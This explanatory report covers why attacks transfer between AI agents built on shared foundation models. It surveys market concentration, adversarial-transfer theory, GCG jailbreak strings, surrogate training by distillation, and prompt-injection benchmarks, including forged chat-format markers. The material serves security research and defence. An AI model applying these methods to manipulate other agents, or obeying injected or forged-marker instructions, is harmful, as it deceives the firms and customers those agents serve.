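# Shared Foundation Models as a Common Weakness of Competing AI Agents

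## What competing agents share, and when an exploit is common to them

Many companies now sell software assistants that shop, trade, write code or answer questions for their customers. Most of these companies rent or download the assistant's language model from a handful of developers instead of training their own. Competing firms therefore often run their products on the same model, so a trick that works against one product may work against its rivals.

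Two online shops that sell kitchen equipment might each have an assistant that reads the product listings and recommends something to the customer. The assistants have different names and instructions but run on the same language model. A seller who lists a blender with both shops tries different descriptions on the first shop's assistant until one makes it recommend her blender over cheaper and better ones. She then pastes that description into her listing at the second shop. It may well work there too, but it may fail if, for example, the second shop cuts every description to fifty words before the assistant reads it, or sorts by price with ordinary code and uses the model only to write the reply.

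### The model and what a firm puts around it

A foundation model is usually defined as a model that its developer trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many different tasks, and *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) adopts this definition. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The model on which a firm builds its product is the product's base model. A firm can use a base model unchanged through the developer's interface. If the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, the firm can also train it further on its own catalogue, merge it with another model, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative.

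An agent is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools on someone's behalf. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses a fairly strict one. Among other things, a product had to make at least three tool calls by itself, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer. A shopping assistant that only recommends products would not qualify, but it still matters here because it reads text written by strangers and its recommendations affect how people spend money.

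The set-up is everything a firm puts around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the customer never sees), tools, permissions, document retrieval and filters. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the predecessor of the survey by Staufer and colleagues, calls much the same thing scaffolding. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, an account of papers that two British regulators published in September 2026, calls it the harness, and reports that firms using frontier models for cyber defence credit the harness more than the model for the value they get.

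Two products built on the same base model can behave quite differently under attack. Published safety tests seldom show how large the difference is, because developers mostly test the model on its own. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documentation for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

### Attacks, and how researchers count them

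A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who types it into the product.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. The blender listing would be an injection if it contained a command to the assistant. If it only praised the blender in terms the model overrates, it would still be manipulation, but a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

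Injection affects products on sale. In 2025, security researchers found that text on a malicious page could make Comet, a browser agent sold by the search company Perplexity, carry out commands. Staufer and colleagues note similar vulnerabilities in Opera Neon, a rival browser agent. Comet and Neon are two of the five browser agents in their survey. These findings are evidence that the two agents share a type of weakness, but they don't yet show that one exploit works on both, since a page written to fool Comet might not affect Neon.

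How an attacker finds a text that works depends on his access to the model. With white-box access, he has the model's weights and can compute which changes to the text push the model towards the answer he wants. With black-box access, he sees only the model's answers and has to guess and try again, as the blender seller did. He can also develop the attack on a surrogate, a model he can study freely, and hope that it works on the real target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built against.

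The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on which attempts are counted. Suppose the seller writes 200 descriptions, 50 of them fool the first shop's assistant, and 20 of those 50 also fool the second shop's. The transfer rate is 40% if one counts only the descriptions that fooled the first assistant, and 10% if one counts all 200. The 40% rate is more relevant to the second shop, because the seller will reuse only the descriptions that have already worked.

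### What rivals may have in common

"The same model" covers several kinds of sharing, and a flaw can sit in any of these layers:

- The weights. Both firms call the identical model, and whatever text misleads it in one place is at least a candidate in the other.
- The ancestry. The firms run different derivatives of one base model, or one firm's model learned from the other's outputs (distillation, in which a student model trains on the answers of a teacher). A weakness may survive the changes or may not.
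- The training data. Two developers who never exchanged a line of code may have trained on many of the same web pages, and a false association in those pages can end up in both models.
- The chat format. Models receive a conversation as one long text, with markers that separate the firm's instructions from the user's words and from the documents. If a model accepts forged markers inside a document, every product that passes documents through unfiltered has the problem.
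- The agent framework. This is the code that gives the model its tools and memory. A bug here can hit products whose models have nothing to do with each other.
- The pages they read. Two agents that consult the same review site take in the same poisoned review, whatever models they use.

The last two layers get less attention than the models, but they are also widely shared. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Supporting the same protocol is a weaker form of sharing than running the same code. A mistake in the protocol's design would affect all 20 agents, while a mistake in one company's implementation would affect only that company and whoever copied it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this advisory group said in February that dependencies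 can create shared attack surfaces and correlated failures "even where the underlying AI models differ". The members were giving opinions and cited no measurements, but the list above suggests that such failures are possible.

### How concentrated the supply of models is

The best official figures come from British finance. In a 2024 survey answered by 118 firms, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, asked firms to list their top three outside providers of cloud computing, models and data. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the three most-named model providers made up 44% of all the model providers named, up from 18% in 2022.

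The 44% is a share of names on lists, so it does not mean that 44% of firms depend on three companies. It is also not specific to language models. Foundation models were only 17% of the uses that firms reported, and the most common technique was gradient boosting, an older method that combines many small decision trees.

The two regulators published their fourth survey on October 26, 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest providers of models over an interface accounted for 54% of reported provider relationships. The top three cloud and computing providers accounted for 79%, up from 73% in 2024. Generative AI now makes up 56% of the systems that firms report, so the new model figure is more relevant to shared foundation models than the old one was.

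The rise from 18% to 44% to 54% probably reflects a real trend. But Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the last two editions. It also notes that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses out of 196, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Shares of this kind also understate exposure, because a firm can name several suppliers. If ten firms each name three suppliers and one supplier is on all ten lists, that supplier has 10 of 30 mentions, or 33%, even though every firm depends on it for something. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which counts firms rather than mentions, 76% of industry respondents use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.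 Since 76 and 57 add up to 133, at least 33% of respondents must use both OpenAI and Google. The chance that two respondents drawn at random both use OpenAI somewhere is about 58% (0.76 squared), though one may use it to summarise emails and the other to screen payments.

The only count of which models AI agents use comes from an academic survey. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agent products and found that, as of the end of 2025, nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The exceptions came mostly from Chinese developers with their own models. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among providers. This makes it easier to leave a model, but we can't infer from it how many customers have chosen a different model from their competitors. The survey also didn't weight products by use, and it selected for prominent products from large companies, so the pattern could be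 quite different among small agents that run on free models.

These numbers give something like an upper limit on one factor in how many firms a single exploit would hit, and only for flaws in the model itself. None of them measures the number of firms hit.

### Four conditions for one exploit to hit many firms

For the blender seller's trick to become a problem for a whole market, four things have to be true together:

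1. The flaw is shared. The rivals' agents have the weakness in common, in whichever layer it sits.
2. The attacker's content reaches each agent. A listing on one shop's site does not reach the other shop's assistant unless somebody puts it there, while one review on a site that all the assistants consult reaches all of them.
3. The payload fits each set-up. A text that tells an agent to send an email achieves nothing where the agent has no email tool, and a text that relies on its full length fails where a firm cuts it short.
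4. Repair comes too late. If the first victim notices quickly and the fix gets to everyone else before the attacker does, the damage stays with one firm.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose 90% of rivals share the flaw, the content reaches half of those, the payload works on half of the set-ups it reaches, and 90% of the remaining firms have not yet repaired anything. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 is about 0.20, so the exploit hits about 20% of firms, far fewer than the 90% that concern about concentration tends to focus on.

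A reassuring estimate can also be wrong, because the attacker controls some of these numbers. He can post the text in more places, write three versions for the three most common set-ups, or look for a universal attack, one text that works with little or no change across many tasks or models. Firms that buy the same ready-made agent from the same vendor also share much of the set-up, so an attack that fits one firm's agent takes little extra work to fit to the others.

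An agent's permissions also limit the damage an exploit can do. Legal 500 reports that, among the full responses to the 2026 British survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. In most cases, a human still made the decision and carried it out. An exploit against an agent used this way also has to get past a person.

A firm that rents its model cannot fix the model itself. Members of the Bank of England's consortium complained of limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. Lewis Silkin adds that 77% of firms in the 2026 survey relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, against 24% for systems from outside. A firm using an outside system may take a while to realize that it has been fooled, but a vendor that finds the flaw can fix it for all its customers at once.

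### Agents that merely err alike

Competing agents can fail in the same way without being attacked. Two shopping assistants built on one model may both misread "dishwasher-safe lid" as a claim about the whole blender, even though no seller meant to deceive anyone, and trading agents on similar models may all sell in the same minute. Economists and computer scientists study this as monoculture, which Bommasani and colleagues extend from decision-makers who use the identical system to those whose systems share components. The older dispute about software monoculture is similar.

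Their measure of it is simple. For two systems A and B it is

H = P(A and B both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails)).

If each assistant is wrong about 10% of products and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong about the same product 1% of the time. If both are wrong 4% of the time, H is 4. An H of 1 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues expected H to rise with the amount of sharing, and for training data it generally did. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment, income and health insurance from US census records, either on the same people's records or on separate random samples from the same dataset. Failures usually overlapped more when the models were trained on the same records. For the credit data, the researchers report almost identical error rates in the two arrangements, so measuring accuracy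 alone would have missed the difference in overlap.

Results for shared foundation models were mixed. In image tasks, models trained from scratch on one small dataset failed together more than models adapted from a common foundation model, the opposite of what was predicted. In language tasks, one light adaptation method left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged and full fine-tuning changed all of them, but failures overlapped about equally under both methods. The proportion of shared weights is evidently a poor predictor of how much failures overlap. The experiment used small classifiers from 2022, which are very different from today's agents, but it is evidence against the assumption that a shared base model must mean shared mistakes.

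Different base models do not guarantee different mistakes, either. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. Gradient Institute also warns that one adversarial prompt could trigger failures in every agent at once. That may be true, but the benchmark results are not evidence for it, because nobody was attacking the models.

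This is because H describes ordinary inputs, not the ones an attacker would send. Two assistants could read ten thousand honest listings with an H of exactly 1 and still both fall for a listing that an attacker spent a week writing, because none of the ten thousand resembled it. Overlapping errors may help an attacker decide where to start. But to learn whether the assistants share an exploit, a researcher has to build one against the first and try it on the second.

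## Why an attack built against one model can work on another

The blender seller tested her descriptions on a shop's live assistant. An attacker who works on a surrogate shows the shop only the finished text, so the shop has no run of failed attempts to notice. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a surrogate, preferably one that resembles the target.
2. He chooses a loss, a number that rises as the model's behaviour gets closer to what he wants. For a seller, it could be the score that the assistant gives her blender.
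3. He changes the input bit by bit so that the surrogate's loss goes up. With white-box access he can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
4. He sends the result to the target.

It is odd that a transferred attack ever works, because the attacker doesn't use the target model until the last step. Researchers have offered several explanations, which partly overlap.

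### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a first-order account, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight line over the short distance the attacker moves. Call the gradient of the surrogate's loss g_S and that of the target's loss g_T, and let the attacker change the input by a total distance of ε. His best move against the surrogate is a step of length ε along g_S. The same step changes the target's loss as follows:

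increase in target's loss ≈ ε × (g_S · g_T) / |g_S| = ε × |g_T| × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the attacker knew the target's weights, he would step along g_T and gain ε × |g_T|. The cosine of θ is the fraction of that gain he keeps when he steps along the other model's gradient instead. When it is 0, the attack has no effect on the target, and when it is negative, the attack helps the target.

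Suppose two numbers describe a blender's listing: a is how much the listing stresses durability, and b is how much it quotes experts. Both start at zero. An assistant recommends the blender if it scores the listing above zero.

- The surrogate's score is a − 1. Its gradient is (1, 0).
- The first target's score is 0.6a + 0.8b − 1. Its gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and the cosine with the surrogate's gradient is 0.6.
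- The second target's score is 0.28a + 0.96b − 1. The cosine is 0.28.

All three gradients have length 1 and all three assistants start with a score of −1, so none recommends the blender. The seller may change the listing by a distance of 2. She puts the whole change into durability because only durability affects the surrogate's score, which rises to 1. The first target's score rises to 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so that assistant recommends the blender too. The second target's score rises only to 0.56 − 1 = −0.44, so that assistant still doesn't recommend it.

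The break-even point is a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, because −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. In general, the attack works when the cosine exceeds m / (ε × |g_T|), where m is the distance between the target's starting score and its threshold. If the target's gradient were twice as long, a cosine of just over 0.25 would be enough. A target can therefore be easy to attack because it resembles the surrogate or because its score is sensitive to small changes in the input.

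Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten eights and nines. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several kinds of classifier, and found that the cosine correlated with the share of its white-box damage that an attack kept on the target. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. Simpler surrogates were usually better than complicated ones, because a complicated model's loss has many small peaks of its own, and an attacker who finds one learns little about other models.

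The results were similar for Android malware, where an app either has a feature or lacks it, and the attacker could only add features. This is a little closer to text, where an attacker can add a word but not a fraction of one.

The gradient account does not cover every case, even in these small experiments. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, have no gradient to align with, but attacks built on other models fooled them on the digits. One tree separated eights from nines by whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost any change to that pixel would flip the tree's answer. The account also doesn't explain why two models trained by different people on different data should have similar gradients.

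### Fragile features that many models learn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the similarity to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst small change to every input. Some useful features are not robust. They predict the label well on ordinary pictures, but a change too small for a person to see can make them predict the wrong label. Ordinary training still rewards a classifier for using these features, and two classifiers trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same ones.

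In the experiment behind this, the researchers altered pictures imperceptibly to change how a standard classifier identified them. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the classifier identified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a human. Then they trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

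The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, when the researchers picked the false labels at random. In a harsher version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the classifier should have learned nothing useful in either version.

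To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. Attacks built on ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if attacks transfer because models rely on the same fragile features. It also fits with work by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss. He designed adversarial pictures that would not transfer, and no good classifier could be trained on them. His pictures also show that a model can have other kinds of weakness, which its rivals need not share.

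*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features depend on the same patterns as the robust ones. If so, the fragile features would be hard to remove without losing something the model needs.

The experiments used image classifiers, so extending the result to shopping assistants is only an analogy. Perhaps good blenders tend to have listings with a dry, technical tone, and every model trained on the web has learned to associate that tone with quality. A seller could then copy the tone without improving the blender.

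### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Text was harder to attack because a model reads it as tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that works despite this, called greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). It adds a short string of tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse. The loss is lower when the model is more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. The gradient only estimates how swapping a token will change the loss, so GCG uses it to make a shortlist of promising swaps. The search tries a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the best one and repeats. To make the string universal, the researchers added up the losses over 25 requests and several open models.

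They then tried the finished strings on commercial models with 388 other requests. The table's second column of figures gives the success rate of one string built against two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of several strings worked.

| Target | No attack | One string | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
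| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People tend to quote the last column, which applies to an attacker who can keep trying. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the researchers also sampled eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied, which makes the attack look even more effective.

Zou and colleagues noticed that success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then started to fall, even though the loss on the open models was still improving. The string was evidently becoming specialised to the open models, much like the attacks on complicated classifiers in the digit experiments.

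These targets are now several generations old, so the rates are not estimates for current products. Later researchers also found transfer much less dependable than the table suggests. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) calls it highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training, and cites *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024). How often attacks now transfer between commercial agents depends on the set-ups around the models as well as the models themselves.

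Zou and colleagues guessed that the GPT models did so badly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which made the surrogate partly an imitation of the target. Their experiment could not confirm this, since the GPT models differed from Claude and PaLM-2 in many other ways.

### Similar representations inside the models

Angell and colleagues tested a related idea more systematically. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, at each of its layers. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representations may exploit the same flaw in the other's.

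The researchers compared which prompts each model represents similarly, because two models can have lists of different lengths, so their numbers can't be compared directly. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation of each one about 80% of the way through its layers. They linked every prompt to its neighbours, the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. The similarity of two models is the number of links that both have, divided by the number that at least one has. If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50 / 150, or about 0.33.

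They measured this for 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They also applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 attack prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A jailbreak's strength was its average score on the source model. An attack succeeded on the target model if at least one of its ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

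For each pair of models, the researchers then measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Strength was never a poor predictor when the two models had very similar representations. It also predicted success well for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity looks more like a sufficient condition than a necessary one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs to compare.

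The study's measure of prediction, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a jailbreak that works on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that doesn't. It can be high even if very few jailbreaks work on the target. An attacker can therefore use the result to choose which jailbreaks to try first on a similar model, but it is a weaker guide to how many will work.

Similar models also tend to come from the same developer, with the same training data and much the same safety training, and any of these could be the real cause of transfer. So the researchers changed the similarity themselves. They took a student model from one family and trained it on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. The teacher never received a harmful request. They did this for three pairs:

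- Llama-3.1 8B taught Qwen-2.5 7B.
- Qwen-2.5 7B taught Llama-3.2 3B.
- Gemma-2 27B taught Qwen-2.5 14B.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. It rose most in the Gemma pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the average prompt went from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new ones that the researchers built on the student with GCG.

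This is the best evidence so far for Zou and colleagues' guess about Vicuna. It also means that keeping weights secret doesn't fully protect a firm, because a competitor or an attacker can ask its product thousands of innocent questions and train a better surrogate on the answers.

The experiment is weaker evidence that representations are the cause, because training on a teacher's answers also changes the student's style and probably its general habits. Angell and colleagues note that transfer and similarity did not rise in step during the training, and suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer. Still, representations clearly contain some of the relevant information. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that simple classifiers using a base model's representations could predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned copy that was not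 used to train them.

### A common habit of following instructions

An attack can also transfer between models whose gradients don't align, simply because developers train all assistants to follow written instructions. Any model that reads English and follows instructions might obey a sentence telling it to rank one blender first.

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) hypothesises that a model may process GCG strings, which look like gibberish, as if they were meaningful prompts. In its experiments, the optimised strings ended up close to meaningful sentences in the model's internal space, specifically the offensive text that the optimiser was trying to elicit. The paper calls transfer between models an open problem.

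*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. The study used GCG to find strings that make models open their answers with a stock phrase of agreement. Some of the successful strings produced harmful answers that looked nothing like that phrase. The paper concludes that these strings were a general way to override the model's instructions and did more than force the first word. It makes this observation only in passing, and a proper test would compare models with and without instruction training while keeping everything else the same. Without that test, the explanation is plausible for plain-language injections and fairly speculative for optimised strings.

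### Images that failed to transfer

Many assistants also accept images, and an attacker can adjust an image's pixels far more finely than the words of a text. Attacks on image classifiers transfer between models, and so did the text attacks of 2023, so one would expect image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised against but had little or no effect on others. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but had no effect on a ninth. It made no difference whether the source and target contained the same language model.

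Attacks transferred only between very similar models. When four models started from identical weights and had overlapping training data, an image built to attack one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it was built on. The effect faded with further training of the same model. An image built on an ensemble of eight close relatives of the target usually worked almost as well as a direct attack. The exception was a target that no ensemble-built image could break. Its developers had trained it in two stages, first the connector that feeds image information into the language model, and then the connector and language model together.

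Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the connector was important. They also conjectured that images give the attacker so much freedom that the search can always find one that works on the surrogates but on no other model. There are about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, compared with roughly 10^100 possible GCG strings.

Gupta and colleagues, whose team included some of the same people, developed the first idea into a general explanation. They distinguish attacks on the input, which all models receive in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which are in a private code. Their proof uses two models that compute exactly the same function:

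first model: f(x) = w · φ(x)

second model: f(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the first model's representation of the input x, w is the set of weights that turns it into an answer, and Q is a matrix that re-codes the representation. Since Q and its inverse cancel out, both models give the same answer to every input, and any attack on x works equally well on both. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation itself, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which may be very different.

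If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first model, the fraction of the damage that carries over is again a cosine, now between w and Qw. In H dimensions, its typical size is about √(2 / (πH)). For H = 4,096, a realistic size for a language model, that is about 0.012, and the attack is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

On this view, an image attack works like an attack on the language model's internal representations, even though the user uploads the image as an input. A connector translates the image into those representations, and each developer trains its own connector.

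Several experiments support the explanation. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed the pictures transferred between them, but attacks that changed the inner layers mostly did not. For language models, the researchers optimised "soft prompts", which are vectors fed straight into the model in place of words. These failed on unrelated models but worked well between 13 fine-tuned versions of one small Llama model, whose internal codes were still almost the same. Text strings built with GCG transferred between vision-language models of the kind that had resisted image jailbreaks. Results for a single string ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, with some sign that a shared language model helped. Attacks also transferred when the researchers skipped the connector and optimised the vectors that normally come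 out of it.

The proof also helps explain Angell and colleagues' results. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so two models that differ only by a rotation would score a perfect 1 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Text attacks would transfer between them, but attacks on representations would not. Two assistants could therefore share weaknesses to text attacks but have different weaknesses to image attacks.

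Gupta and colleagues admit that real models differ by more than a rotation, and their soft prompts gave unstable results from one run to the next. They also studied only models with a separate connector. Some newer models process images and text together from the start, and the explanation may not apply to them.

Some image attacks do transfer between models. *ADVEDM* (2025) uses four public image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, to build attacks that target chosen objects in photographs, and tests them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Success fell by roughly 20% and 30% for the two versions of the attack, compared with a setting in which the attacker knew part of the target, but remained substantial. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and notes that an earlier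 method achieved 22% against Google's Bard.

The attacks in *ADVEDM* only have to change what a model recognizes in an image, which is easier than jailbreaking it into giving harmful and useful answers that it would normally refuse to give. That may be enough for a seller, who doesn't need to break an assistant's safety training if a doctored photograph makes the assistant mistake a plastic jug for a glass one.

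## One attack against different products built on the same model

Rival products built on the same base model share the same weights, so an attack on both doesn't have to transfer between models. If it works on one product and fails on the other, the difference comes from the products' set-up or from chance, since a model can answer the same input differently each time.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) represents an agent as A(m, f), where m is the model and f is the code around it. This code prepares the model's input, carries out its tool calls, determines when to stop and formats the answer. A researcher can find out what f contributes by keeping m fixed, changing f and repeating the same attacks.

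In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks. OpenClaw is a popular open-source personal assistant, Nanobot is a lighter alternative, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's version of OpenClaw, which restricts the agent's access to files and the network. The researchers hid harmful content in a skill file (a set of working instructions that the agent loads), an email or a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action, such as putting the attacker's values into an email draft.

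| Framework | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Switching frameworks changed the overall attack success rate by at most 8.6 percentage points, while switching the model inside OpenClaw changed it by 35 points, from 40% for Sonnet to 75% for GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the model and framework together, but the benchmark has only 120 test cases, and chance could easily produce a difference of 8.6 points. The totals also don't show whether the same attacks succeeded in each framework, since rates of 40% and 48.6% could come from almost the same set of attacks or from entirely different ones.

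*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) also found that the model mattered most. It tested attacks that plant something in an agent for later, and varied only how the attacker framed the text. Success ranged from about 13% on GPT-5.4 to about 94% on a Qwen model, while the eight framings usually differed by less than 20 points on any one model. If two firms share a model as weak as the Qwen one, an attacker probably doesn't need to find exactly the right wording for each firm's agent.

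### The b3 benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues, from the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, built the b3 benchmark to compare models while keeping the rest of the agent fixed. It uses "threat snapshots", each of which represents one moment in an agent's run. A snapshot contains everything the model would receive at that moment, the place where the attacker's text goes, and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1. Researchers don't have to run the whole agent, because the model's only information about earlier steps is what its input contains.

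The researchers built snapshots for ten invented products. One is a travel planner that reads a malicious website, and another is an investment adviser that reads a doctored company report. Each product had three versions:

- a system prompt with minimal security instructions
- a stricter system prompt, with more harmless text in the input where that made sense
- the minimal prompt plus a judge, which was the same model in a second role

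The attacks came from an online game. The researchers recruited 947 players and assigned each to one of seven models. The players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers then ran every successful attack on all seven models and kept the best seven for each version of each product, 210 in total.

They tested 34 models in three versions of each of 10 products. They ran each product's 21 attacks five times against every version, which gave 3,150 scores per model. A model's vulnerability is the average of its scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4 scored 0.20 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.59. Reasoning made most models more secure, but larger models were not clearly more secure than smaller ones.

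Haiku 4.5 was also the most secure in each of the three versions, and the best and worst models performed consistently whether the prompt was weak or strict. This suggests that two firms that build on a weak model will both be fairly exposed, whatever prompts they write. But a stable ranking doesn't show how much a defence helps, since a filter could halve every model's score without changing the order.

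The 210 attacks are also unusual because the researchers chose ones that worked on several models. When they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the attacks for ten new products with different goals, the attacks became substantially weaker. The models still ranked similarly by vulnerability, with a rank correlation of 0.75. So a model's general weakness seems to carry over between products, but an individual attack becomes much less effective unless someone adapts it well.

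### Attacks in the model's own chat format

Firms that build on the same base model normally also share its chat format, the markers that identify who is speaking. Developers train models to prioritize the firm's instructions and the user's words over text returned by a tool. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested attacks that put forged markers in this text so that the model mistakes the attacker's words for a message from the firm or the user.

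They used two standard collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, plain injections succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, while those with forged markers succeeded 32.05% of the time. On InjecAgent, the two rates were 15.13% and 45.90%. When the attacker also invented a persuasive conversation between the user and the assistant, the average success rate on InjecAgent rose to 52.33%.

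The researchers then attacked models using other models' formats. They measured how similar two formats were by having a language model turn each set of markers into a list of numbers and taking the cosine between the lists. Attacks succeeded more often when the format was more similar to the target model's own. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 followed 17.5% of plain injections and 54.8% of those in its own format. It followed 47.0% of injections in the most similar other format, Kimi K2's, and 19.2% of those in the least similar, Grok-2's. The trend was weaker for GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI.

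Developers of closed models keep their formats secret, but the format of an open model from the same developer can work well instead. GPT-oss's format raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the format of Google's open Gemma 3 model raised it only from 8.2% to 10.3%, and most other formats did worse than plain text. An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses can put several formats into one text, which worked better than plain injection on all three models that Chang and colleagues tested.

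A single score for a model can also be misleading. Attacks that forged Llama 4's own format succeeded 79.4% of the time on InjecAgent but 17.2% on AgentDojo. Attacks that forged GPT-oss's format succeeded 14.2% of the time on InjecAgent and 51.4% on AgentDojo. Each model's weights and the attack technique were the same in both collections, but the tools, tasks and attackers' goals were different.

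### What each part of the set-up does

A stricter system prompt weakens some attacks but rarely stops a good one. Chang and colleagues tried warning the model about injections, marking off outside data and repeating the user's request. Even with these defences, injections with forged markers succeeded more often on Qwen-3 and Grok-3 than plain injections did with no defence.

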